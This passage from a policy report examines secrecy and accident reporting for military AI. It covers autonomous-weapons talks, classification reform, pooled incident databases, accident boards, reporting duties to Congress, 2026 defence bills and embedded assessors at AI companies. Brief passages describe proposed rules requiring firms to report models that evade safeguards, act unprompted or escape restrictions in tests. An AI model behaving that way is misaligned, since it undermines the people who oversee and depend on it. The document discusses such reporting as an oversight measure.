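The main formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" also disappeared during the last night. The decision begins work on international rules but leaves open what they will cover and whether they will be binding.

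It contains no known commitment to share information about accidents or faults. An earlier draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposed little sharing. It encouraged a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices" on legal reviews of new weapons, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might break the laws of war. The drone encounter might not qualify, since it could happen without anyone breaking those laws. Even if it did qualify, North's report would stay in North.

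The group's final report, adopted in September 2026, was weaker. In a transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair summarised the report as covering a definition of the weapons, the relevant law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, and did not mention information sharing between states. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute.

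The definition may also leave out many relevant systems. The 2025 draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". South's boat needs an operator's approval to fire, so it could fall outside the rules even though its software produced almost everything the operator saw. The new instrument's content is still undecided, so it could include a duty to exchange warnings, but every member would have to agree.

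### Would states tell the truth?

Sceptics doubt that states would exchange warnings honestly even if they agreed to do so. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to change the present order and so do not want stability in the American sense. However, a War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of agreements found that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. The 1987 INF Treaty followed some of the worst years of the Cold War, including the Able Archer scare.

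A more specific worry is that states will report selectively, as they have under the treaty banning biological weapons. Since 1987 its members have been expected to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories. The Soviet Union filed them while running a huge secret weapons programme, and for many years fewer than half of the members filed anything. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any fact that helps it, whether or not an agreement requires it to. If they are right, voluntary reports will contain plenty of reassuring information and few embarrassing faults, which makes them unreliable for estimating how often systems fail.

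A state could also attack deliberately and blame its software. Suppose South thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If North would call either one an accident, South learns nothing from the message. But North might back up the message with a visible sacrifice, such as keeping all boats of that type in port for a month. If every honest government would do this but only 30 percent of deliberate attackers would, seeing the boats stay in port raises the chance that it was an accident to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 77 percent.

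On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The two countries had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and that August dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The admission helped keep the incident from escalating, but Pakistan had no way to check either explanation.

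## Which changes would let hazards be studied while real secrets are kept?

India investigated its own missile accident, and Pakistan had no way to check the result. Bereaved American families have faced a similar problem with their own government since *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a Supreme Court case about an air crash.

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said it contained military secrets. The trial judge offered to read the report alone and decide whether it did. The government refused, so he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling by six votes to three, though no judge at any level had read the report. It held that judges should not insist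 on reading a document, even in private, if the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that it would expose military secrets.

In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report through the internet. It described an engine fire and heat shields that the Air Force had ordered but nobody had fitted, and it did not explain how the secret equipment worked. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because details of the bomber and its mission could reasonably have seemed sensitive at the time. Even if those details were sensitive, an independent reader could have withheld them and released the finding about the heat shields. Today's ban on using classification to hide error is just as hard to enforce without an independent reader.

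### What each remedy would repair

Each remedy would narrow some of the five gaps that secrecy can leave: fault records that are not pooled, interactions between compartments that are not studied, too few independent reviewers, little knowledge of rivals' systems, and deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect.

| Remedy | Gaps it would narrow | Main cost or risk | Has anyone tried it? |
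|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release after ten years | Too few reviewers and deep secrets, both late | Some harmful releases | Only at 25 years, with many exemptions |
| Weighing the value of disclosure | Too few reviewers | Lawsuits and slower decisions | Yes, for some declassification from 1978 to 1982 |
| Pooled incident database | Unpooled records, some interactions | One leak could expose many faults | Yes, in aviation |
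| Accident board with cleared staff | Too few reviewers, interactions, some deep secrets | Salaries, friction with commanders | Yes, for civil transport and nuclear weapons plants |
| Required reports to Congress | Deep secrets, for a few members | Staff time | Yes, for covert action |
| Assessors inside the organisation | Too few reviewers | Disputes over redaction | Yes, at AI companies since late 2026 |
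| Questions before research begins | Rivals' systems, in part | A little of each manager's time | Yes, at IARPA |

None of these would reveal much about a rival's systems, which would take agreements of the kind the previous section described.

### Changing the classification rules

Hathaway proposes that classified information should be declassified automatically after ten years, except for nuclear weapons information and the identities of living intelligence informants. An agency that wanted to keep anything else secret for longer would have to persuade an independent board of former officials, historians, journalists and civil rights advocates. At present the person who wants a document has to ask for a review, so her rule would move the burden to the government.

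The 25-year rule was meant to be automatic, but it let agencies exempt whole series of files, so staff still had to review the records. The official who then ran the Information Security Oversight Office called the result "enforced systematic review". He thought a 40-year rule could have had narrower exceptions. If he was right, a ten-year rule would produce even more demands for exceptions, and the success of Hathaway's proposal would depend on how often her board refused them.

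Ten years is also a long time in AI. The report on the imagined targeting aid would become public in 2036 instead of 2051, but by then the army would probably have replaced the software several times. Historians would benefit more than the crews who use the aid now. Declassifying a document removes the threat of prosecution for disclosure and one of the grounds for refusing a public request, but as Hathaway notes, it does not oblige the government to publish the document.

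A rule requiring officials to weigh the value of disclosure could take effect sooner. The 1978 order applied this test only when officials were deciding whether to declassify information that still met the requirements for secrecy, and it presumed that such information needed protection. According to an explanation quoted in Quist's chapter, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the next order dropped the test to avoid trouble in court, not to take away officials' discretion to consider competing interests. A new order could therefore restore the test and send disputes to the interagency appeals panel, though the panel already has a long backlog.

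Quist suggests borrowing standards of proof from the courts. If disclosure could do severe damage, officials would have to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt that the benefits outweighed the harm before leaving the information unclassified. For lesser damage, the benefits would only have to be probably greater. Under this rule a warhead design would stay secret, but a warning not to use a targeting aid at dusk might not. The rule is hard to apply because officials have to estimate how useful a fact would be to people they have never met, such as an engineer on another service's drone programme.

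### Pooling accidents and near misses

A database of military AI incidents would not need to show every user everything. For the fault with tractors, it could hold three versions:

- **The full record**, with images, error rates and the software version, which only the programme and a small central staff could open.
- **A safety notice** to every cleared team with similar software, telling them to test it on farm vehicles in low sun.
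- **A public summary**, perhaps a year later, which might say that the armed forces had received 14 reports of lighting errors and fixed nine of the faults.

The central staff would need access to every compartment to look for interactions between systems. They would also need usable records of when AI played a part, which the American military said it lacked for its 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria. A sensible first step is to make the software log its version, what it showed the operator and what the operator decided.

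The benefit of pooling records depends heavily on how many people report. In the earlier example, ten units that pooled their records had an 80 percent chance of seeing a recurring fault at least twice in a year, assuming crews reported every fault. The chance falls to about 44 percent if they report half, and to about 17 percent if they report a quarter. This is a strong reason to protect people who report their own mistakes, as the Air Force's safety boards and NASA's reporting system do.

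Once reports are collected, someone also needs the job of looking for patterns in them and the authority to close a route or restrict a weapon. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil transport accidents, reported 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport since October 2021. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These data were already available to the Federal Aviation Administration.

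The Pentagon has part of the necessary structure. In December 2021, Congress created a Joint Safety Council there to set common standards for mishap data and analyse the data across the services. Adding a category for AI mishaps would cost much less than building a new organisation. But the council belongs to the department whose mistakes it studies, so it does little to provide independent review.

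### An accident board with cleared staff

Nuclear weapons oversight shows that reviewers with security clearances can publish a great deal about hazards, even in one of the most secretive parts of government. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants and laboratories. Its staff hold clearances, and some work permanently at the sites. The board publishes its recommendations and regular reports from these on-site staff. It cannot order changes, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. The board's history does not prove that it has prevented accidents.

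The Energy Department has resisted some of this scrutiny. In 2018 it issued an order restricting the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress changed the law in 2019 to reaffirm that access. An accident board for military AI would need the same legal right of access from the start.

Such a board could have helped after the strike on the school in Minab. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, which gives the established facts without naming a cause. A military equivalent could have stated within weeks that an American missile had hit the school and that investigators were examining old intelligence. It could also have warned other targeting staff at once, with the details in a classified annex. And it could have examined whether a classification rule had kept information from someone who could have prevented the accident, a question that military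 inquiries often leave out.

Wartime strikes are harder to investigate than air crashes. Investigators may need evidence from enemy territory, and a mistaken strike can be a crime, so witnesses may need lawyers as well as promises of confidentiality. A statute also does not guarantee investigators' independence. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, a few months after he dismissed the inspectors general.

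### Telling Congress before and after

Deeks has proposed a law on national security AI modelled on the rules for covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. Under those rules, the president must approve each operation in writing and cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. The congressional intelligence committees must normally hear of an operation before it begins, but in extraordinary cases the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. Deeks's law would similarly require approval by the president or another senior official, and notice to Congress, for a small set of high-risk uses of AI.

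This would make some deep secrets shallower, at least for the members who received the notices, and would leave a record of who approved the use. But a notice of approval describes what officials expect a system to do, so Congress would need a second report after any serious failure. Presidents can also evade the duty to notify Congress. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress, which learned of them that November after a Lebanese magazine published the story. Congress tightened the law in 1991.

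Some weaker reporting duties for military AI are already law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes those in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, part of a yearly series of laws that set defence policy. If the Pentagon waives its review process for an autonomous weapon, it must notify the defence committees within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, name the system and give the reason for the waiver, but it may include a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports to the same committees on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

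The 2026 act also requires a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An AI tool in a small compartment could therefore be exempt from the required assessment, even if it helped to choose targets.

### The bills of 2026

According to Vincent, the bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require companies to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, what security measures they use, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions. Companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. These requirements would be in addition to the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for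 reporting incidents and faults.

The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill had contained a very similar provision since June. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have spent $1 billion or more on AI research over three years. It also covers contractors that use such a company's model. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations, whose stated purpose is to protect the Pentagon from risks from contractors' security practices. A company might usefully report that its model had escaped its restrictions in a civilian test, but reports of military accidents would need a separate system.

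Basumallik and colleagues write that the House and Senate drafts also included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. These provisions are closer to the pooled database, though their value would depend on whether reports were shared across compartments. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found many reporting requirements in the Senate version and a more industry-friendly approach in the House. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an early draft, included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212.

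The later text also addresses the withdrawal of the weapons test reports. In June, the heading of section 212 in Bill Sponsor's copy of the House bill mentioned only deputy directors for the test office. By 8 December, the heading in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also included "availability of annual reports". The existing duty to report each year by 31 January, described in PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 10, §139*, did not keep the old reports online. A new duty would have to specify where the public can read the reports and for how long. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has archived the withdrawn reports on its site.

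| Measure | What it requires or covers | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice to Congress within 30 days of waiving the autonomous weapons policy | Law |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Assessment framework by June 2027, assessments of major AI systems by January 2028 | Law |
| October 2026 Senate bill | Reports from large AI contractors to the Pentagon | Proposed |
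| Senate defence bill, section 1634 | Regulations with the same aim within 180 days | Proposed |
| Fiscal 2027 defence bill, section 212 | Deputy directors of the test office and availability of its annual reports | Bill, not yet law |
| Deeks's statute | Written approval of high-risk AI and notice to Congress | Academic proposal |

### Assessors inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The company's "An update on independent evaluators" compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

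OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A defence ministry could copy much of this, as the resident staff at nuclear weapons sites show. Redaction would be the hardest part, because a weapon's dangerous behaviour may itself be the secret, whereas an AI company can usually remove a training method from a report and leave the warning about the model's behaviour. A cleared assessor might also commit a crime by explaining why a ministry's cuts were misleading, while an assessor who thinks a company's cuts are misleading can say so publicly.

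A law could reduce this problem by letting assessors take the full report to congressional committees and to an independent panel with the power to overrule redactions. The public version could state how many passages officials had removed and whether the assessors objected, so readers would know whether there was a dispute even if they could not see what it was about.

The ministry should also not be able to choose its assessors and dismiss them at will. Assessors at the developer would see only part of the problem. METR's staff at Anthropic could examine how Claude was trained, but Anthropic has no record of the military's prompts, so a second group would have to work where the military uses the model.

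### Questions before the work starts

Some hazards are easier to prevent at the design stage, before there is any accident to report. The checklist that Jason Matheny used for new programmes when he directed IARPA was meant for that stage. Breaking Defense reproduces it from Danzig's report. In summary, the questions are:

1. How long would a rival major power, or a well-funded terrorist group, need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it?
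2. If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would we regret having developed it? How long would any lead last?
3. How might foreign intelligence misinterpret the programme, and how could we reduce that risk?
4. Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
5. Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
6. What could a red team do to help answer these questions, and whose criticism would you particularly respect?

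Answering the questions takes little effort and does not require anyone to release a secret. The third is one of the few remedies that address how a rival might react, and the last is a way to get criticism from outside the programme. But most of them are about theft and misuse, and none is directly about accidents. A useful addition would be "Which other systems could this one affect, and who is cleared to study them together?" The managers who answer also want their programmes to go ahead, so an independent reader would be valuable here too. Nobody has published a count of how many programmes were changed or stopped because of the answers.

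### Leaks, cost and speed

Officials have good reason to fear leaks from pooled records. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies shared more information with one another, and the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a secret military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied more than 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut the network's access to its cable database. A similar leak of AI faults could show an enemy how to deceive dozens of weapons at once, and the reaction could end the sharing. These risks are a reason to let only a few dozen people search the full records, log every search, and give everyone else only the safety notices.

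The Pentagon argues that cuts to its weapons test office will save money, while critics warn that they could lead to costly mistakes, Terrill reported. Defense Secretary Hegseth put the saving at more than $300 million a year. The NTSB has about 400 staff and costs roughly $140 million a year, about one eight-thousandth of the $1.15 trillion in the House defence bill. A military AI board would probably be smaller than the NTSB, although clearances and secure offices would make each employee more expensive. It would also take up engineers' and commanders' time, which its budget would not include.

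The objection that the Pentagon's present leaders emphasise most is delay. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument against long reviews before deployment, since a rival may not wait and companies release new models several times a year. It is a much weaker argument against reporting faults in AI already in use. If operators rejected 10 percent of 1,000 recommendations a day and spent five minutes reporting each rejection, the reports would take a little over eight hours in total, about one person's working day.
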